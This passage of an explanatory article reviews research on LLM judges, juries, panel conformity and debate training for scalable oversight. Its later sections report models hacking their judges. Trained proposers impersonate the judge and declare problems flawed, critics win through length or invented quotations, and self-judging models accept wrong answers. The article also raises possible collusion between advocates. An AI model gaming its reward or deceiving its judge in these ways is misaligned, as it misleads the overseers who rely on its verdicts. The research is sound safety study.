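The experiments on the ten topics can't show how often this happens, because the researchers didn't report how often Opus 4.5 itself knew the right answer. A direct test would use questions that Opus gets wrong, and compare two Opus advocates with a pair in which a model that believes the right answer defends it. Choosing advocates from different companies wouldn't be enough if both had learned the same mistake.

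In the refund dispute, all three models might believe that a courier's "undamaged" scan proves the coffee machine arrived intact, when the scan records only the condition of the outside of the box. The customer's advocate could then overlook the best objection to the scan, and the judge would have no reason to ask about it. A person who had worked in the courier's warehouse might spot the mistake at once, even if they followed the rest of the argument less well than the models.

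## Do juries and court-style panels do better than a single judge?

A jury does better than a single judge if its members make different mistakes. Suppose the refund shop puts each dispute to seven judges, each right 80% of the time, and follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right in 96.7% of disputes. With three judges, it would be right in 89.6%.

Voting can also make verdicts worse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven independent judges is right 29% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer each judge is more likely to give.

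Both results depend on independence, which is unlikely when the jurors are seven copies of one model reading the same transcript.

### How correlated mistakes shrink a jury

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a beta-binomial model to calculate what a jury gains when its members' mistakes are correlated. Let p be the accuracy of one juror and ρ the correlation between jurors' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Each case also has its own value q, the probability that any one juror gets it right. An easy dispute might have a q of 0.99 and a confusing one a q of 0.1. The model draws q from a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β:

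α = p × s

β = (1 − p) × s

s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is close to 0, s is very large and q is about the same in every case, so the jurors err independently. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0 and q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the jurors are right together or wrong together. The jury's accuracy is the probability that more than half of its votes are right. For jurors who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results:

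| Correlation between errors | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 96.7% |
| 0.3 | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

At a correlation of 0.3 between jurors, seven jurors do worse than three independent ones. At 0.7, seven jurors give the shop less than one more correct ruling per hundred disputes than a single judge would.

The researchers measured correlations closer to those in the bottom two rows. They built each jury by sampling one model several times, at a higher randomness setting so its answers could vary. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A formula for independent votes missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, a broader set of answer pairs. The beta-binomial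 model missed by only 0.8 and 0.4 points, though it had the advantage of correlations estimated from the juries' own votes.

The paper's example of a jury that barely improves on a single judge poorly illustrates how correlation between jurors limits gains. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five. Because it was right less than half the time alone, five independent jurors would have done worse, at about 43%. The formula's large errors across many juries are better evidence of the effect of correlation.

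Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent. Different models can still choose the same plausible but wrong answer, especially when they all receive the same prompt.

Some of the errors that jurors share come from the order in which they read the answers. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the MiniMax models changed 11.7% to 14.7% of theirs. If every juror reads the answers in the same order, a preference for the first one pushes all the votes the same way. Showing half of the jurors the opposite order would split those votes and reveal that the ruling depended on the order.

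A unanimous jury can be less reliable than it seems. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), several leading models graded debating systems and often agreed strongly, partly because models from the same family tended to agree with each other. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus didn't reliably match the official scores.

### Votes by people who have read a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests juries on its debates about ten scientific topics. It combines people's individual verdicts into group votes, either by simple majority or by weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence.

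Confidence-weighted groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards (p = 0.028). Simple majorities rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. These percentages would fit 72 groups, in which case weighting would have given only two more right verdicts than simple voting, both before and after the debate.

The rise of almost 20 points measures how much debate improved the group votes, not how much better a group does than one judge. In the two experiments, with 219 participants, individual accuracy also rose, from about 47% to 61%. After the debate, the weighted vote was about five points more accurate than the average individual.

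Voting made the debate's effect look larger because it moves accuracy further from 50%. If three people are each right 47% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority will be right about 46% of the time. If each is right 61% of the time, the majority will be right about 66% of the time. The results for weighted voting are close to these figures, which suggests that people's errors were much less correlated than those of model copies. However, 72 groups are too few to measure the correlation well.

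Talking to each other or to AI models didn't clearly improve people's accuracy further. In one experiment, groups of two to four judges discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their individual accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. In another experiment, each person talked to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

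### Panels of models

The researchers also formed panels of three or seven models and again planted a true or false belief in each judge. They split each panel between the two beliefs as evenly as possible, two to one or four to three, and gave the majority the false belief in half of the panels. Since judges usually followed their planted beliefs, accuracy started near 50% in most conditions.

Debate among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised the accuracy of a simple vote from 50.5% to 53.8% and of a weighted vote from 52.5% to 55.3%, but neither gain was significant. Using seven copies didn't significantly improve the final accuracy of either kind of vote. The weighted vote of seven reached 62.1%, but it had already scored 63.1% before the debate. The researchers think this was because confident minorities outweighed the majority more often in the larger panels.

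Some panels then discussed the case for three rounds. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Without the consensus requirement, discussion made little difference to panels of three copies. In panels of seven copies, the judges' accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Discussion significantly helped only panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, raising the judges' average individual accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). A majority vote taken before the discussion might also have beaten 58.3%, but the researchers didn't test voting with diverse panels. It is therefore unclear whether the discussion was worth the 21 messages it added, one from each judge in each of three rounds, to the seven verdicts needed for a vote.

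### How conformity affects a panel

When judges discuss a case, each one learns which answer the others prefer. In a panel split two to one, the outvoted judge reads two sets of arguments against its view and only its own in favor. In panels of three copies of the same model, outvoted judges changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, outvoted judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%.

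Conformity pulls judges in the minority toward the majority's belief, whether that belief is true or false. In panels of three copies of the same model, discussion lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 84.7% among judges given a true planted belief and raised it from 3.9% to 15.3% among those given a false one. Average accuracy barely changed because true and false beliefs were in the majority equally often.

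If outvoted judges simply gave in, the panel would reach the verdict its majority already favoured. Conformity therefore explains why discussion rarely corrected a wrong majority, but not, by itself, the five-point loss in accuracy under forced consensus. That loss came mostly from panels whose majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. In some of these panels, either the outvoted judge must have won over part of the majority or the panel must have failed to agree on the right answer. If the two kinds of panel were equally common, accuracy in panels with a false majority rose only from about 5% to 6%.

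Outvoted judges also weren't equally stubborn. The table shows how often they changed their answers in discussions that didn't require a consensus:

| Panel | Outvoted judge with the true belief | Outvoted judge with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies of the same model, judges with the true belief gave in more often than those with the planted false belief, even though they were more confident on average. Either the wrong side argued more persuasively or judges with the false belief held on to it more firmly. In diverse panels, judges with the false belief gave in more often, so discussion raised accuracy. This reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges.

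Diversity itself may not be the cause. The diverse panels could include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which became more accurate after a debate even when they judged alone with a planted false belief. These two models may give up such beliefs more readily than Claude Sonnet 4. The judges in diverse panels also received different personal backgrounds in their prompts. Testing a panel of seven copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would help separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of which models are included.

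### D3, a courtroom for grading answers

The most favourable results for a court-style system come from Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*. D3 picks the better of two answers to a question. Advocates argue for each answer, a judge scores their arguments, and a jury of five reads the anonymised transcript and votes. Each juror plays a character, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. If the jury ties, the judge's scores decide.

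D3 has two procedures. In the short one, MORE, three advocates for each answer write arguments at the same time, and the system merges them into one case per answer. In the long one, SAMRE, a single advocate for each answer revises its case over several rounds, using the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument. SAMRE stops when the gap between the two sides' scores stabilizes, or when it reaches a limit on rounds or tokens.

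GPT-4-Turbo played every role in the main tests and was also the single judge used as a baseline. ChatEval, another baseline, is a panel of models with different characters that discuss the answers. The table gives agreement with the reference verdicts on three sets of answer pairs, and the average number of tokens per comparison on the first:

| Set-up | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens |
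|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3, short (MORE) | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, long (SAMRE) | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

The long procedure uses about 50% more resources than the short one and gains little more than a point, but its stopping rule seems useful. Of 1,200 evaluations, 58% stopped by the second round, and the rule used 40% fewer tokens than a fixed five rounds. Forcing the debate to continue changed only 6% of the verdicts.

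Most of D3's lead seems to come from the jury. To separate the effects of jury size and characters, Harrasse and colleagues tested four versions on MT-Bench:

| Jury | Agreement | Verdicts unchanged when the answers swap places |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no character | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a character | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no characters | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with characters | 85.1% | 94.8% |

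One juror without a character scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge who read no speeches. The advocates' arguments didn't improve this juror's accuracy if it read them, and if it didn't, we can't tell from this comparison what they contributed. A test is still needed in which five jurors vote after seeing only the question and the two answers.

The gain from four extra jurors is also surprisingly large for copies of one model. If five jurors were each right 72.5% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 86.8% of the time. D3 reached 81.3% without characters, which implies an error correlation of only about 0.13 under the beta-binomial formula. With a correlation of 0.7, close to the lowest values measured for LLMBar juries, five jurors would reach just 73.1%. GPT-4-Turbo's errors may be less correlated on open-ended questions than the other models' errors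 were on LLMBar, but the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

The characters raised agreement from 75.2% to 80.9% on subjective tasks such as writing and role play, but only from 80.1% to 80.6% on coding, mathematics and factual questions. The choice of characters mattered little. Random sets of five from a pool of 50 averaged 85.9%, compared with 86.1% for the researchers' own set.

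The paper's token counts may be too low. If one judge needs 850 tokens to compare two answers, five jurors would need 4,250 to do the same, before reading any speeches. Yet the reported total for the short procedure is 3,050, which also covers six advocates and a judge. The paper's text also puts the long procedure at 4.65 times the token use of a single judge, while its token counts give about 5.5 times.

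AgenticSimLaw's hearing barely improved accuracy, but it had no jury, so it doesn't show whether D3's approach would work better for legal cases.

### Does discussion beat a vote?

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, argue that discussion among jurors is worth the extra computation compared with a vote in which each juror gives one verdict without talking. Seven copies of one model judge a case, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own for up to ten rounds. They stop when they all agree. If they still disagree after the last round, the majority decides.

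Hu, Tan and colleagues prove that discussion beats an initial majority vote under certain assumptions. They assume, among other things, that at least one juror starts with a correct understanding of the task and that jurors who share an understanding respond independently. The independence assumption is doubtful for copies of one model, and the researchers acknowledge that strong shared biases could violate it.

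In their experiments, discussion beat the majority vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, did worse in six and tied in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points. The largest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on LLMBar, and the largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model on most of the six datasets, gained on all of them, while the smaller models had mixed results.

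The simple vote also added little. Across the same 22 combinations, seven votes beat a single verdict by an average of 1.2 points. The beta-binomial model predicts such a small gain when jurors are highly correlated.

The panels quickly became unanimous, whether or not they were right. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult judging tasks, the number of correct jurors varied widely at first, but by the second round of discussion most panels had either seven correct jurors or none. This looks much like the conformity in panels of Claude Sonnet 4, except that nobody planted these jurors' beliefs.

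To save money, the researchers stopped the discussion when the number of correct jurors per question had almost the same distribution in consecutive rounds. They stopped after two to eight rounds and lost at most about one point of accuracy compared with running all ten. But this rule requires knowing which verdicts are correct, so a shop would have to choose the number of rounds in advance using old disputes with known answers. A five-round discussion also needs about five times as many responses as a vote, and each juror has to read the others' earlier responses.

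Pairing a weak judge with a strong one can produce a much larger improvement, but perhaps only for the weak judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-4B and the stronger GLM-5.1 exchanged rebuttals on LLMBar for up to three rounds. Their joint accuracy rose by 24.3 points to 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the pair did no better than the stronger model by itself. Pairs from the same family and pairs of strong judges gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

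Even these gains may not come from discussion. The software recorded a vote for answer A when it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and kept the previous verdict when it couldn't read a later one. The experiment didn't save the raw responses, so nobody can tell how many changed verdicts came from these rules.

Harrasse and colleagues cite a broader comparison, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) by Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, which found that discussion among copies of one model seldom beat simpler methods, even though it used more computation. The paper argued that panels should combine different models. The October 2026 results for diverse panels are consistent with this, but juries with mixed models still make correlated errors.

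### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Giving jurors different roles might be a simple way to make them less alike. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* with a strict judge and a lenient one, both copies of the same model. The strict judge was instructed to assume that a text had flaws, and the lenient judge to give credit where it could. They scored a text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The final score was the average of the two.

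The texts were 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles, which human readers had scored on scales equivalent to 1 to 5. Error here means root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance from the human score, with large misses counting more. The table averages the results of six models:

| Set-up | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Average score, essays | Average score, summaries |
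|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | – | – | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 0.64 | 0.68 | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.97 | 0.88 | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Strict and lenient judges discuss | 0.94 | 0.81 | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral judges discuss | 0.73 | 0.69 | 3.25 | 3.96 |

The strict judge pulled the lenient judge's scores down. Their average essay score was 0.59 points below the human average, while an even compromise would have put it about 0.33 points below. After reading the other's reasons, the strict judge was told to accept only strengths it could verify in the text, and the lenient judge was told to lower any score it had given without evidence. These prompts may have contributed to the drop, because a spelling mistake is easier to prove with one example than an essay's overall quality.

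A shop that used a strict and a lenient assessor to set refund amounts might therefore get mostly strict rulings. It could instead average the assessments they make before reading each other's.

Discussion between two neutral judges did much less damage, so Song and colleagues blame the roles rather than the discussion. But two judges produce ten evaluations of each text over five rounds, and on average they were no closer to the human scores than one judge's single evaluation. The near tie on summaries may overstate the value of discussion, because the single judge's prompt for that task included an instruction to be strict that the two neutral judges did not get.

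The lenient judge alone had the lowest error, but this doesn't make it the best judge. The human scores were high, so a generous judge will land near them even without distinguishing good texts from bad ones. The single judge's ranking of the texts was slightly closer to the human readers' ranking than the lenient judge's was.

Results also varied between models. GPT-4o-mini's essay error rose from 0.52 with a single judge to 1.21 after the strict and lenient judges discussed, while Gemma-3-27B's didn't change. Two neutral copies of Qwen3.5-27B did better than one on both tasks. None of the four tested combinations that gave the strict and lenient roles to different models beat the best single judge, Gemma-3-27B, on either task.

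To test whether the judges were anchoring on each other's scores, one version of the experiment showed them only each other's reasons. The error rose further, to 1.04 for essays and 0.99 for summaries, and the judges ended further apart. Sharing scores seems to have helped them agree, but not always on an accurate score. Copies of Qwen3.5-9B started a full point apart on the essays and almost agreed after one exchange, on a score well below the human readers'.

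### Consistency and cost

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, are more positive about panels. They measured whether judges were consistent, without using human verdicts. A consistent judge shouldn't change its preference when two answers swap places, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The test has 650 questions with six answers each. In its harder version, all six come from the same model, so they are close in quality.

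Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were the best of the 13 general models tested, but their preferences were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Panels of models improved performance by up to 15%, but having a single judge write its own grading criteria first also helped. It reduced inconsistency between swapped answers by 16.1% and contradictions across whole sets of answers by 11.0%. This only requires some extra text from one judge, so it is probably worth trying before paying for a panel.

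Across the models tested, judges with more consistent preferences also tended to be more accurate on LLMBar, where the right answers are known.

Feng and colleagues avoided human verdicts because people often disagree about which answer is better. They cite a finding that human annotators agreed only 63% of the time on MT-Bench, one of the sets on which D3's reported agreement with human judgements was 86.3%. D3's score could be higher than 63% if D3's researchers compared it with the majority verdict of several people or left out ties and disputed cases, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how they chose the human verdicts.

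## What happens when advocates are trained to win?

An advocate trained to win verdicts can learn to exploit any systematic error the judge makes. Suppose the refund shop's judge slightly favours longer speeches. With untrained advocates, this bias causes a few wrong rulings. If the shop trains its advocates on the verdicts, they will write longer and longer speeches for as long as length helps them win. This is judge hacking, a form of what researchers call reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the behaviour it was meant to encourage stays the same or gets worse.

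Training also changes what counts as success. DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses debate only to produce the reward during training. It then keeps only the proposer's first answer, discards the critic and the later speeches, and measures success by whether the trained model solves more problems correctly.

### Training without an opponent

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when nobody argues against the proposer. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems in a rigid format that left little room for reasoning, which Zhou chose to keep its accuracy low. The model then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and training pushed it towards answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%,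 but only about 20% were right, the same as before.

Let a be the proposer's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false positive rate. Then

share of answers accepted = a × t + (1 − a) × f

The share accepted cannot exceed 1, so it can exceed the accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a. With 21% accuracy before training, the gap could reach 79 points, and it reached about 74. In a version where the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time, so the gap could reach only 16 points, and it was about 9. The risk of the judge accepting wrong answers is therefore greatest on problems the model usually gets wrong.

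Rewarding the model for the judge's verdicts caused the problem, since rewarding it for matching the correct answers produced no such gap. The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. A larger Qwen model accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards, and a Gemma model went from 76% to 92%. Zhou then trained the proposer against three judges from different families that all had to accept an answer. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Training can therefore lead a proposer to exploit the errors that jurors share, which are the same errors that limit how much a vote can add.

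Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. A judge prompted to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even with the proposer's answer in view. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming problems, the same rule made the weakest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The rule therefore suits a judge that can already do the task. Zhou did not test debate, which is supposed to help a judge that can't.

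### An early success with hidden stories

In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael showed that an opponent could make training safer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate stories that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side, whether or not that side was correct.

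The trained advocate won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version before this training. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points on 433 questions, a small but statistically clear gain.

Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but its accuracy did not improve. Half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer, so the judge must have started accepting more wrong answers as well as more right ones. If its accuracy stayed at the consultancy average of 68%, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from about 18% to 32%.

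Training also changed the two models' speeches in different ways. The debating model quoted 96% more words from the story after training, while 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. Versions of the debating model that did well with the training judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they may have been learning the quirks of the training judge.

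Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Judges were right 77% of the time after debate and 75% after double consultancy, and one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates. As in the other hidden-story experiments, the benefit probably came mostly from the extra evidence.

### DeepMind's proposer and critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate training on competition mathematics, with nothing hidden from the judge. The model they trained belonged to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. One round of training works like this:

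1. The proposer (the paper's "generator") reads a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
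5. Both rewards update the model, which plays both roles. The judge is frozen, meaning that it never changes.

The main baseline left out the critic. For an approximate upper limit, the researchers trained another copy by checking its final answers against the correct ones. They measured accuracy on problems that they had kept out of training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
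| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and rewards based on the correct answers, which is only two points of accuracy. The researchers estimate a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

The bigger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Accuracy levelled off with a critic, but without one it fell while the reward continued to rise. A laboratory that lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it can't simply stop training at that point.

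One weakness of the comparison is that the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training alone might delay judge hacking, although it wouldn't obviously raise the peak. A baseline trained at the same slow rate would help settle this.

### How reliable the judge remained

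The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposer gets 75 of 100 problems right both early and late in training:

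| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 75% | 90% | 0.73 |
| Late | 74 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 94% | 79% | 0.34 |

The proposer's reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.94, although its mathematics has not improved. The judge's accuracy still looks good because most answers are right, but its MCC has fallen by more than half.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. MCC fell steadily without a critic, but adding one kept it stable for much longer.

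The transcripts show that, without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, adopted an authoritative tone, and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts but didn't develop these habits.

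Judge hacking also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. This may be because the same trick can work on the judge for every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

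### Critics that win by length

The critic also learned to hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured longer text. According to the researchers' post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This may be because a right solution earns no more reward than a wrong one when the critic always wins, so the proposer has nothing to learn from.

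The researchers responded with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty that grew with the excess. This restored the balance, and accuracy was similar under all three limits. But a critic with 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle mistake in a long solution, and the judge may then accept the solution. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy held up. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the advocates.

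Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. One prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions, and another asked for the strongest case against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later, and both prompts led to the same behaviour. A critic that persuades the judge to accept a correct solution gets a reward close to zero, so it learns to stop conceding.

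The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study improved verdicts partly because they were free to agree with the proposer. A developer who trained a critic on a reward of 1 − r would probably lose that honest second opinion.

The DeepMind team can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it. They compare the ideal critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth, so that only a very solid solution survives. Their critics fell short. They pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also quibbled over the wording of problems and demanded that the judge rule in their favour.

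Rewarding the critic for honesty may also be difficult. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic against an unchanging proposer. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When its reward instead depended on leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too noisy to learn from.

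### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expected a weaker judge to depend more on the debate. To test this, they turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. They then trained the model without a critic, with a critique, and with a critique followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

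The judge stayed most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable without a critic, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had made no difference.

The speeches were poor. The critic bluffed and invented quotations, and the proposer replied with capital letters and accusations. But the rebuttal still seems to have returned the judge's attention to the mathematics. When Elasky and colleagues tested untrained advocates, rebuttals added almost nothing, even with their weakest judge. Rebuttals may become more useful once training has taught the critic to make things up.

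### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who found more judge hacking in a similar experiment. The proposer in that experiment also became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the hacking got worse during training.

The two halves of that result are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack every solution so harshly that the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 62.5%. But a right solution still earns six times as much on average as a wrong one, so the proposer still has a reason to solve the problem. Arcadia Alignment says of its own experiments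 that the judge's verdicts don't have to become more accurate, provided they favour right solutions on average.

This works only while some difference in reward remains. In DeepMind's runs without a word limit, the critic won so often that there may have been almost no difference left.

Several differences could explain why judge hacking got worse in one experiment and stayed under control in the other. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, from a standard set called MATH. The DeepMind researchers say the model in that experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of these problems and judge most of the solutions, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are right, a critic can seldom win by finding a real error, so it earns most of its reward from spurious objections.

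DeepMind used harder problems and a more capable model, updated all of the model's parameters, and penalised long critiques. Its critics hacked the judge without that penalty, so limits on length may matter as much as the harder problems. Nobody seems to have changed these factors one at a time. The prover-estimator experiment by Guan and Hou doesn't separate them either, because it also changed the protocol.

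### Does the critic need training?

The experiment by Arcadia Alignment suggests that an untrained critic may be enough. It imitates training by selection, so the model itself never changes. For each problem, the researchers rank 50 solutions by the judge's score, from 1 (lowest) to 50 (highest). They then calculate what would happen if they drew n solutions at random, allowing repeats, and kept the one with the highest score:

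probability of keeping the solution ranked k = (k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

The top solution's chance of being chosen rises from 2% with n = 1 to about 18% with n = 10, so a larger n imitates more training. The same calculation strengthens the critic by favouring the critiques that lower the judge's score the most.

Choosing the best of ten critiques brought no measurable gain over an ordinary critique on programming, puzzles or formal proofs. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that averaging the judge's score over many critiques greatly improved the choice of solution. Using the harshest critique usually added little.

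One of the study's examples suggests why a more persuasive critique may not be a better one. Two critics tested a proposed formula on a walker who starts in the middle of a row of three points and moves at random. They needed the average number of moves it takes to visit both ends. The correct answer is five, because the walker reaches one end in one move and then takes four more on average to reach the other. The formula gives six, so it is wrong.

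One critique also arrived at six and found no error in this case, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The other critique gave the true value as four, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The critic did pick a case where the formula fails, but its value of four was also wrong.

The DeepMind researchers concluded the opposite, that the critic must learn alongside the proposer, because fixed critics did no better than no critic in their preliminary experiments. Selecting from 50 solutions may be too weak a test of whether the critic needs training, because it can't teach the proposer a trick that works across many problems. Long training can, and the proposer might then find weaknesses in a fixed critic too.

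The experiments also used different models and prompts. Arcadia's critics wrote without private reasoning, and its main experiment used so few problems that it could easily have missed a small benefit. A clearer test would train one proposer against a fixed critic and another against a critic that also learns, both for a long time and with the same judge and word limit.

### Tasks without an answer key

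These experiments mostly use mathematics and programming, along with some puzzles and stories, because researchers need to know the correct answers to detect judge hacking. All the judges that supplied rewards were AI models, so the experiments can't show whether an advocate trained this way would learn to exploit a person.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect subjective tasks to be harder, since a judge has less to check a persuasive argument against. But mathematics has its own disadvantage, because the judge rules on the final answer and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right number. Even after the critic exposes a flaw, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer is wrong. Debate might work better where the judge has to assess the reasoning itself.

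Deliberate deception is also largely untested. The researchers prompted some proposers to give wrong answers, but training overrode the prompt, and these models reached about the same peak accuracy as normally prompted ones. They call this a relatively mild test because ignoring the prompt and solving the problem may be easier for a prompted model than deceiving the judge. A model that had already learned to deceive might behave differently. If both advocates were trying to fool the judge, they could cooperate, and the critic would then provide no protection.

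For tasks without an answer key, the post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests training small models with a small judge and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This would work only if the more powerful judge didn't make the small judge's errors, but the larger Qwen judge in Zhou's experiment made some of them.
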